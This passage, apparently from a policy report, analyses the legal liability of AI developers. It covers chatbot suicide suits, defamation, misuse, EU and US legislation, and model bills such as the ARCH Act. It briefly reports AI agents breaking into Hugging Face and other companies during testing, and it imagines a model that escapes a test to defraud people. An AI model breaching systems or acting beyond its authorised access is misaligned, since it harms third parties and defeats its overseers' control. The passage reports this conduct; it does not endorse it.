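| Carelessness or defect | Chat records help | Depends on which safeguards were reasonable | Hard to show from one wrong answer |
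| Causation | Disputed if the user was already unwell | Disputed, because the criminal chose to act | Very hard for any one person to show |
| Defences | Free speech, the user's own conduct | Free speech, the criminal's share of the blame | Free speech |
| Collection | Usually possible | Possible unless the harm is very large | Each loss is too small to justify a suit |

### When a chatbot harms its user

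In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, in a Florida federal court. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide, and she blamed his conversations with one of the app's characters.

Garcia's loss was certain, but it was unclear whether product liability law covered it. American courts have mostly refused to treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical object, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let Garcia's case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*. On this reasoning, a parent might sue over a missing age check but not over a character's opinions. Conway also let Garcia pursue a second, much richer defendant,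 Google, for its alleged role in developing the technology, according to a report published by the Free Speech Center.

Garcia's case never reached a jury. A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Character Technologies, its two founders and Google had agreed to settle. They also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, CNN's Clare Duffy reported, but the terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

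A settlement can compensate a bereaved family years sooner than a trial would. But if its terms stay private, other developers and their insurers learn little about what a similar death would cost them. Settlements also slow the development of the law, because courts clarify it only when they decide cases.

The family of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They argued that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Such evidence matters because American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. The family also argues that ChatGPT was less safe than an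 ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

In February 2026 a California court ordered twelve cases against OpenAI, including Raine's, to be coordinated (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). Five of the eight cases in the original coordination request concerned the deaths of users aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Coordination makes it cheaper for each plaintiff to prove a defect. If an expert study of the model cost $2 million, few families could pay for it alone, but 50 could split it for $40,000 each.

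By July there were about two dozen suits. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, in litigation that could last for years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Nearly a year after the Raine family sued, Judge Ethan Schulman was still deciding which lawyers would lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. In November the parents of a 13-year-old sued Google (Euronews, 2026, *Parents sue Google after 13-year-old allegedly used AI to plan suicide*).

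Causation is likely to be the hardest step in many of these cases, because people in distress may come to harm even without a chatbot. Civil courts generally ask whether the defendant's fault more likely than not caused the loss. Suppose 200 of a chatbot's users would have had a breakdown anyway, and a defect raises the number to 300. The chance that the defect caused any one breakdown is then a third. On these figures alone, no user can win, and the developer pays nothing for the 100 breakdowns it caused. If the defect raised the number to 500, the chance would be 60%. All 500 users could then win, although the developer caused only 300 of the breakdowns.

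A court could solve this by awarding each victim a share of the loss equal to the probability that the defect caused it. In the first case, 300 victims would each receive a third of their loss, so the developer would pay for the equivalent of 100 breakdowns. Courts seldom do this, but they can rely on evidence about the individual victim instead of averages when they have it. Unlike most products, chatbots often leave a written record of what the user said and how the system replied.

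### Free speech and platform immunity

Character Technologies, whose chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), argued that the free speech protections of the US Constitution's First Amendment barred Garcia's claims. Conway answered that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", according to Courthouse News. She was not prepared to call the output speech at that stage of the case, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive it.

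The free-speech group FIRE considers the judge's analysis cursory and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The settlement then ended the case before trial.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports that supporters of the defence worry juries will punish creators for the behaviour of a tiny part of their audience. In the same article, law professor Mary Anne Franks replies that the Constitution doesn't protect all speech, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide.

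The distinction between design and ideas may resolve few disputes, because a chatbot's design affects users mainly through the words it produces. In May 2026, Google asked a judge to dismiss a suit over the suicide of a Florida man who had used its Gemini chatbot, arguing that the complaint described design faults but was really about the chatbot's output, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). A plaintiff can reply that a system for detecting users in crisis is a safety device, whatever the chatbot says to them.

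If courts accept the free-speech defence, they could rule out strict liability for much of what chatbots say. The defence would be much weaker for an AI agent that breaks into a bank's computers, because the harm comes from what the agent does.

Developers may also defend themselves with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. A social network can use it when a user posts a false accusation. A chatbot developer has a harder case because its own system composes the answer, even if the answer draws on other people's writing.

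The protection may also weaken for platforms that help their customers create content. In *Bouck*, a court let claims proceed on the theory that a social media platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the court made no findings of fact and that the decision does not bind other courts.

### When a criminal uses the model

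A stranger's claim faces an extra obstacle when a criminal chose to do the harm. A widow has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, saying that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. She has also had to answer a free-speech defence, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

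Courts increasingly ask whether the developer could have foreseen the misuse. If it could not, the crime counts as an "intervening cause" and the developer owes nothing. Van der Merwe and colleagues think many kinds of AI misuse would count as foreseeable, because researchers and AI companies have publicly warned of them. For example, a developer that has published a report on how criminals might use its model to write malicious software would have difficulty arguing that it could not have foreseen that crime.

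Judges have leeway in deciding what harm was foreseeable, and they can also reject a claim because they think liability would be bad for society. Some have rejected claims against gun manufacturers for this reason, even when the misuse was foreseeable. Each American state has its own tort law, so a claim that succeeds in one state might fail in another.

The victim must also show that the model made a difference. This is easy if the criminal could not have written a computer worm without the model, but much harder if the model repeated advice that he could have found with a search engine.

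A jury may then divide the blame. Suppose it awards $10 million and assigns 80% of the responsibility to the criminal and 20% to the developer. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the developer pays $2 million. The victim will probably never collect the other $8 million, because few criminals have that much money.

Two suits against OpenAI over one family's deaths show how complicated the proof can become. The first, in state court, claims that ChatGPT contributed to Stein-Erik Soelberg killing his mother, Suzanne Adams. The second, brought by Soelberg's estate in federal court, claims that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. On 13 April 2026 the federal judge refused to pause the estate's case for the state one because he doubted that the state court would resolve all the issues, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't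 be halted* (2026). The two courts may therefore reach different conclusions about the same chatbot and user.

### When falsehoods mislead the public

Defamation law already provides a remedy for falsehoods that damage a particular person's reputation. Robert Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google for defamation in Delaware in October 2025. He listed 22 statements its AI tools made over about two months, including false claims that he had committed sexual assault and had a criminal record. Google did not contend that any of the statements were true.

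On 24 July 2026, Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, but she didn't decide whether Starbuck should win. At this stage in Delaware, success only has to be "reasonably conceivable", and Google had assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory. Google made three arguments in the motion, none of which was Section 230 immunity.

To show that other people had seen the statements, Starbuck relied partly on output from Google's AI, which put the number of users who had received false information about him at 2,843,917. He also described two people who had asked him about the accusations. Google replied that the user count was unreliable because his own complaint was that the AI's output was fabricated. According to Claims Journal, the AI's output was also his source for the claim that Google had deliberately built in a bias against him. A chatbot's output about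 its own workings is weak evidence, but an outsider may have little else until a court orders the developer to hand over its records.

A public figure must also prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. A developer doesn't read most of its model's answers, so it can plausibly deny knowing about any one of them. Starbuck responds that he had warned Google repeatedly since December 2023. Such warnings may help someone who discovers the falsehoods early, but most people don't know what answers chatbots give others about them.

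Falsehoods that don't name anyone are much harder to sue over. Suppose a model misleads 50 million people about a financial product and each loses $2. The total harm is $100 million, but nobody will go to court for $2. A class action, which combines many people's claims in one suit, might help if a court found the claims similar enough. The developer would argue that the users read different answers and had different reasons for buying.

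A disrupted election may not give voters a legal claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that this kind of damage doesn't translate easily into injuries or lost property. The model by Guerreiro and colleagues involves a similar harm, in which everyone loses a little whether or not they use the algorithm. The proof that full liability works best therefore applies to a kind of harm for which courts are especially unlikely to make developers pay full damages.

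### Tracing harm through an AI system

*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) describes hypothetical accidents with cleaning robots, delivery drones and classroom robots. It argues that an expert investigating them would face serious difficulties even if the defendant cooperated and supplied its documents, training data and logs, partly because these systems learn statistical patterns instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

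A vision system may recognise an object in most photographs but miss it in unusual light or from a new angle. If a drone fails to detect a person for this reason, no engineer can point to a faulty line of code. The victim has to show that better training data or another design would have prevented the accident, and proving this could cost more than the claim is worth. If the system keeps learning after its sale, the version that caused the accident may no longer exist. The European Union's new product liability rules ease the victim's burden of proof.

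The victim also has to choose whom to sue. One company may have collected the data, another trained the model, a third adapted it and a fourth put it into a robot, and each can blame the others. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company is easier to sue, while the American developer's responsibility remains unsettled.

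Sometimes the victim doesn't know that AI was involved. A person whose bank password has been stolen may never find out that the thief used a model, let alone which one. Open-weight models are harder to trace, because a thief who runs one on his own computer leaves no record with the developer.

He may also have used a copy whose safeguards someone else had removed. Manufacturers can often escape liability by showing that another person altered the product in a way they couldn't have foreseen. An open-weight developer would find this hard to argue if people had removed the safeguards from its earlier models within days of release. But courts usually don't impose strict liability for dangerous objects that have left the manufacturer's control, so the victim may have to prove that publishing the model was careless.

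Agents, which act on a user's instructions with little supervision, raise a similar question. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that an AI agent doesn't itself "access" a computer under American hacking law, because a person does. Mike Masnick writes on the technology blog Techdirt that it is hard to decide which person. His article followed reports that OpenAI's tools had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and that Anthropic's models had breached three companies in security tests. These incidents resemble the earlier example of the escaped worm, but they are easier to trace than most because the developers were running the tests.

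National borders add further obstacles. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal, but never did. Tran uses this example to show that even one person's complaint raises questions about which country's courts should hear it and whose law applies. If the developer keeps its money abroad, a victim who wins at home may still have to persuade a foreign court to enforce the judgment.

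When harm takes years to appear, it is harder to prove, and the developer has less incentive to prevent it. Witnesses leave, companies delete records, and the time limit for suing may expire. Even a successful claim can take years or decades to reach judgment. If a developer can earn 5% a year on its money, a $100 million payment ten years from now costs it about $61 million today, unless the court adds interest.

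Older cases show one way to deal with missing evidence. In 1980 the California Supreme Court heard a case about women who had developed cancer because their mothers took a drug called DES during pregnancy. Many companies had sold the same drug, and the women couldn't tell which had supplied their mothers. The court allowed them to collect from the manufacturers in proportion to market share. This works less well for AI, because models differ. If a developer that had spent heavily on safeguards had more customers than a careless competitor, it would pay more of the damages even when the competitor's model caused the harm.

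### Contracts that move the bill

A developer can ask the companies that deploy its model to promise to repay any damages it has to pay (an indemnity). It can also limit what its own customers may claim. These terms don't bind people who never agreed to them. A developer owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. For example, Google says that its AI tools carry a disclaimer about their accuracy, but the tools' answers could damage Starbuck's reputation even if he never used them.

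An indemnity can weaken the developer's incentive to prevent accidents. The developer in the earlier example could spend $3 million on a test to cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 10% to 5%. If a rich deployer has promised to repay all the damages, the test saves the deployer $5 million in expected damages and the developer nothing. The developer will still run the test if the deployer can check that it did, because the deployer will pay up to $5 million more for the safer model. If the deployer can't check, the developer will skip the test.

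Now suppose the deployer has only $20 million. After an accident, it could reimburse the developer for that amount, but the developer would have to pay the other $80 million itself. The test would save the developer $4 million in expected damages, so the developer would run it despite the indemnity. This holds only if the victim can sue the developer directly.

### Raising damages to make up for escape

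If some victims never collect, courts can award higher damages in the cases that succeed. According to *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998), when a developer pays for a harm of h only with probability q, the award should be h/q. The developer's expected payment is then q × h/q = h, the whole harm.

If q is 25%, the award for a $100 million harm should be $400 million, with $100 million in compensation and $300 million in punitive damages. That is the most Florida would allow, because it limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. If q were lower, the developer would pay too little on average under this limit.

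The developer must also have enough money to pay the award. A company with $250 million would lose all of it in a quarter of cases, so its expected payment would be only $62.5 million. In general, the expected payment of a developer with assets of y is the smaller of h and qy, even if courts set every award correctly. The table shows the results for a developer with $100 billion.

| Chance that the developer pays | Award needed for a $100 million harm | Largest harm for which the developer expects to pay in full |
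|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 million | $100 billion |
| 50% | $200 million | $50 billion |
| 25% | $400 million | $25 billion |
| 10% | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion | $1 billion |

Poor enforcement therefore has the same effect as taking away part of the developer's wealth. If victims collect damages a quarter of the time, a company with $100 billion has no more reason to prevent a very large disaster than a company with $25 billion that always has to pay.

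Estimating q is difficult because nobody can count the thefts that victims never traced to a model. It also differs between harms. A developer can hardly hide a fatal crash, but it may escape nearly every claim over stolen passwords. If courts multiplied all awards by four, developers would pay too much for the crash and too little for the thefts. In the Key Largo case, the total award was about 5.7 times the compensatory damages. The formula would justify this only if Tesla paid for about 18% of the harm from such crashes. If no voter can bring a claim over a disrupted election, q is zero, and multiplying damages can't make the developer pay for that harm.

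### Anthropic's copyright settlement

The largest payment by an AI developer in this period came from a copyright dispute. Authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for copying their books without permission. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books could be lawful, but that Anthropic had no right to build a library from pirate websites. In September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works.

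The authors had little trouble with the steps that are hard for other plaintiffs. The pirate libraries had catalogues, so lawyers could list the books Anthropic had downloaded. Public records showed who owned the copyrights. The copying was itself the legal wrong, so the authors did not have to trace a later injury through the workings of a model.

American copyright law also lets authors collect damages without proving how much they lost. It allows $750 to $150,000 for each registered work, with the highest awards reserved for deliberate copying. For 500,000 works, the total would be between $375 million and $75 billion. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to settle, even though it could have bought many of the books for $30 each.

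The settlement shows that an AI developer will pay a very large sum when the law fixes the damages and someone can list the victims. A legislature could fix damages for some other harms, for example by setting a payment for each person whose data a developer exposed. A fixed payment would work badly for a cyberattack that cost one victim $50 and another $50 million.

### From single victims to a disaster

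Some parts of proving a claim would be easier after a disaster than in a dispute over a chatbot. Thousands of deaths would clearly count as harm, and governments would investigate the cause at their own expense. Courts hearing the current suits could also decide questions that would matter after a disaster, such as whether a model is a product and how far developers must guard against foreseeable misuse.

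Other steps would be harder. If a terrorist used a model to make a biological weapon, the developer would argue, as OpenAI does in the Florida State University case, that it could not have known his plans. If the model was open-weight, investigators might never recover the computer he ran it on. Judges also sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" damages unfair.

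The suits do put some pressure on developers. On the day the Raine family sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services. But, like the carmaker that paid only for ordinary crashes, a developer that expects only suits of this kind has little reason to take precautions that work only against disasters.

Difficulty proving harm further reduces what a developer with limited assets expects to pay. In the earlier example of a possible $1 trillion disaster, a developer with $100 billion expected to pay only $10 million of society's $100 million expected loss, assuming victims were certain to win in court. If victims had only a 25% chance of winning, the developer would expect to pay $2.5 million.

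## Attempts to write AI liability into law

A legislature can remove some of the obstacles that victims face in court, for example by declaring software a product or by making developers hand over evidence. The European Union has gone furthest. In September 2022 the European Commission, its executive arm, proposed two directives, which each member country must put into effect through its own laws. One, the revised Product Liability Directive, passed in 2024 and applies from 9 December 2026. The Commission withdrew the other, the AI Liability Directive, in 2025.

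### Europe's two directives

The AI Liability Directive would have helped victims who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume that a company's breach of duty led to the system's harmful output. For instance, if a bank had broken a legal duty to check its lending system for bias, a rejected applicant would not have had to show exactly how that failure led to the rejection.

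According to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission dropped the proposal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. It also thought national governments and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree on a text.

The surviving law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 product liability directive. Software, including AI, now counts as a product, and a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it took care. This is narrower than strict liability in the economic models, because the victim still has to show that the product was defective.

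Two provisions of the EU's Product Liability Directive make it easier for victims to prove their case. If a victim presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that courts can demand the evidence in an understandable form, so a developer may have to organise its test records rather than hand over unsorted files. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim who shows that a defect is likely can ask the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

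If the new rules raised the chances of proving the defect and causation from 80% to 95% each, the victim's overall chance of success in the earlier six-step example would rise from 26% to 37%.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It leaves out purely financial losses, discrimination and breaches of privacy, and only individuals can claim, not companies. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Under the directive, a customer whose agent lost 50,000 euros on a bad trade would get nothing, and neither would voters after a disrupted election.

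The new law also removes two financial limits. The 1985 directive allowed countries to cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from a single defect at no less than 70 million euros. Victims also had to pay for the first 500 euros of property damage themselves, a rule that *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) lists among those removed. Januschewsky, an Austrian who builds his own software, adds that manufacturers can be liable for faulty updates, and for failing to supply security updates while they still control the software.

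A defence that could matter a great deal for AI frees a manufacturer from liability if it proves that scientific knowledge at the time of release could not have revealed the defect. Under full liability, a developer pays even for dangers nobody could have known about, so it has a reason to hold back a system it doesn't understand. The defence removes that reason, although it doesn't protect a developer that merely failed to look for the defect. Finland has long refused to allow the defence, while Germany keeps it for most products.

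Many countries are late in writing the directive into national law. In August 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, by Reed Smith's count. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, Januschewsky reported. At least four of the 27 countries had therefore passed laws by early December, and others with drafts may have done so during the autumn.

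An EU directive doesn't bind private companies directly, so a victim in a country that missed the deadline for writing it into national law has to rely on the old rules. Even in countries that met the deadline, the new rules cover only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) predicts that courts will need time to clarify what the rules mean in practice. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that could make the presumptions easier to obtain than the directive allows, and courts may have to decide whether the two countries can do this.

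On 22 October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during testing, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability act. The Product Liability Directive would be of little use in such a case because the victim was a company. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist vice-president, called the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the new act to cover testing and development as well as products on sale.

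Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had repeatedly said much the same at a summit in Dublin the week before. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can fine developers, but the fines go to the public purse and don't compensate anyone. The centre-right is divided on this. Axel Voss, one of its German members, has criticised the Commission's enforcement and spoken of gaps in the law.

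### California's veto and its smaller reform

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage or mass deaths from a biological weapon.

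This was a negligence rule that the state's attorney general would enforce. If a violation caused harm, the attorney general could seek damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. The bill also required courts to disregard corporate structures set up to avoid liability, and it voided contracts that shifted this liability to someone else.

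Wiener weakened the bill as it went through the legislature. Anthropic had asked him to rely on penalties after a disaster instead of letting the state punish developers for poor precautions beforehand, and he largely agreed. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and several members of Congress opposed it.

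Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, when smaller specialised models could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He didn't reject liability in principle. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million, but the law gives victims of a disaster no new right to compensation.

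Newsom also signed AB 316 in October 2025. Since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability in California by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the example of the escaped worm, the developer could not use this defence, but it could still argue that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the escape, or that the victims were careless too. AB 316 doesn't create a new claim, so it makes little difference to a developer that has another good defence.

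### Competing bills in Congress

In September 2025 senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would treat AI systems as products throughout the United States, settling a question that has divided courts. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, this is meant to make companies design for safety instead of rushing products to market. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General would have four years to sue.

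The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, if the victim sued afterwards. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warns that this raises questions of fairness and due process. Retroactive liability would help people who have already suffered harm, but it can't change how much care developers took at the time.

The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Other proposals would restrict state law much more. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year halt to most state regulation of AI, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

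In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Democrat who later drafted the CLAIM Act, proposed a shorter halt of three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft also required audits twice a year, and that labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed it.

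A halt on these terms might leave ordinary negligence suits alone, because negligence law doesn't target AI. It would be a greater threat to a state law that imposed special liability on AI developers. In September 2026, senators were negotiating a draft that would put a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

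Congress had enacted none of these proposals by December 2026. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In October, Trahan released the CLAIM Act on the same day that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

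### Two model bills for the states

On 24 July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a bill for state legislatures to copy. The act would make developers strictly liable for disasters. The institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would make it easier to sue over defective models, whatever the size of the harm.

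The ARCH Act covers a company that has used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run and controls a general-purpose model capable of causing a catastrophe. It exempts deployers, distributors, cloud providers, universities and ordinary users, although victims can still sue them under other laws. A parent company is also liable if it manages the AI work day to day, so a large company couldn't protect itself by moving that work into a subsidiary with few assets unless it also gave up daily control. Passive investors and lenders remain protected.

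Catastrophic harm means any of the following:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
- substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of another asset on which the state's security, economy or public health depends
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

Deaths and injuries count toward the threshold even if they happen separately, as long as they fall within twelve months and involve models from the same developer. A popular chatbot could reach the threshold if families could prove that it caused 100 separate suicides in that period.

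Any threshold creates an odd incentive for developers near it. A cyberattack that did $1.1 billion of property damage would make the developer strictly liable for all of it. If the damage was $900 million and no critical infrastructure failed, victims would have to prove negligence or a defect. If they couldn't, the developer would save $1.1 billion by reducing the damage from $1.1 billion to $900 million, but nothing by reducing it from $900 million to $100 million.

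Above the threshold, the bill makes the developer liable whether or not it was careful. It declares the development, training and release of frontier models "abnormally dangerous", a category that American judges are reluctant to extend. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) supports this approach partly on the grounds that victims can't prove negligence when the developer keeps the records of its design, training and safety decisions in-house.

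When several developers have contributed to the same model, for instance because one adapted another's open-weight system, the victim can collect full damages from any of them. The developers then divide the bill among themselves according to how much each contributed. This rule, called joint and several liability, helps the victim when one of the developers has no money.

Like AB 316, the ARCH Act rules out the defence that the AI acted autonomously. It also cancels contracts that limit the developer's liability, force victims into private arbitration or make a deployer reimburse the developer for damages. But victims still have to prove that the model caused the catastrophe. The bill doesn't address the argument that a terrorist's choice was the real cause, and no state statute can remove a defence based on the US Constitution's protection of speech.

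Open-weight developers are liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that occurs within five years of release, including one caused by a modified copy. After that, this clause no longer applies, though copies may still be in use. Even five years of strict liability could stop a developer from publishing a model that does more good than harm, if the developer captures little of the benefit.

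The ARCH Act doesn't cap damages, but it also doesn't require insurance or set up a fund. According to its findings, these disasters are too large for victims or deployers to absorb or insure against, but developers can't pay for the largest of them either. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion disaster, if victims were certain to win in court, the amount a developer with $100 billion expects to pay would rise from $2.5 million to $10 million, which is still only a tenth of the expected harm. Compulsory insurance would add little, given Trout's limit on commercial cover.

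Under the Frontier AI Product Liability Act, a frontier model is a product even if customers use it only as an online service, and its developer is the manufacturer. If someone else altered the model, the developer avoids liability only by proving that the change was both unforeseeable and the cause of the harm. This defense doesn't cover routine fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) or any change that the developer should have known its release of the model would make possible, so an open-weight developer could rarely blame people who remove its safeguards.

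Under the bill, courts deciding whether a model is defective should consider whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time, how well the developer guarded against misuse and theft, and whether independent testers had enough time and access. Following the industry's usual practice or a government regulation would not be a complete defence.

Developers would also have to keep test results, incident reports and logs for six years. If the records were missing, the court could assume that they would have hurt the developer's case. This would make developers less tempted to avoid investigating their own models, because failing to test would also count against them. Unlike the ARCH Act, the bill makes deployers and distributors liable for their part in the harm. This preserves their incentive to be careful, which matters for systems like the medical AI that De Chiara and colleagues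 studied.

Both bills apply if anyone could use the model in the state that adopted them, so a single large state might affect every major developer. But courts could object to a state deciding cases about harm that happened elsewhere. The ARCH Act would also be an obvious target for a federal law that stopped states from regulating AI development.

### Protection in return for meeting safety standards

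Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional and has advised the White House on AI, proposes shielding AI developers from some lawsuits if they meet private safety standards. A government commission would license private organisations to set the standards. A developer that chose one of these organisations and passed its yearly audit would receive a safe harbour from suits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the commission found that an organisation had neglected its job, it could withdraw the licence, and every developer relying on that organisation would lose protection.

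Ball compares AI to the telephone and electricity networks. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company just because the criminal used a telephone, but a power company may have to pay if its badly maintained lines start a fire. His safe harbour likewise wouldn't protect a developer whose model escaped during a test and defrauded people.

The comparison depends on how well the supplier can prevent misuse. A phone company can't listen to every call, but an AI developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and watch for suspicious customers. Open-weight developers are more like a phone company because they can't monitor who uses their models, but they choose what to publish.

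Certification works much like negligence with the standard of care set in advance, so it has the same advantage when a developer has little money. In the earlier example, a strictly liable developer with $40 million skips the $3 million test because the test reduces its expected damages by only $2 million. If passing the test earned full protection from liability, the developer would run it, because it would save the entire $4 million it would otherwise expect to pay in damages. Clear standards also protect a careful developer from juries that judge its decisions with hindsight.

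A developer whose certification protects it from liability has no financial reason to do more than the certifier requires. Suppose another precaution costs $1 million and cuts the remaining chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 3%. It would prevent $2 million of expected harm, but the developer would skip it because it owes nothing for an accident either way. Victims would have to sue the customer who misused the model.

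Ball expects competition to make certifiers quicker and more expert than a government agency, and harder for interest groups to capture. Competition could also lower standards, because developers choose who audits them. If one certifier demanded the $3 million test and another accepted $500,000 of paperwork for the same protection, most developers would choose the paperwork. The commission would have to notice the laxer certifier before an accident happened. Certifiers might be stricter if they had to put up money that they would lose after a disaster, or if developers had to carry insurance.

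Other bills would protect developers on easier terms. The RISE Act, which Republican senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from lawsuits over mistakes that professionals such as doctors make when using AI tools. In return, developers would have to publish details of how each model works and where it fails. As in De Chiara and colleagues' model, the protection would weaken developers' incentive to make their tools' answers accurate.

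In Illinois, SB 3444 would protect AI developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they publish safety and transparency reports, unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). It covers events that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, cause at least $1 billion in property damage, or involve AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction. The ARCH Act imposes strict liability for events of almost the same size.

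The table shows what would happen if a terrorist used a model to kill 200 people and the developer had been careful but not perfect.

| Proposal | What the developer owes | What it must do before the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | All the harm, if the model caused it | Nothing specific |
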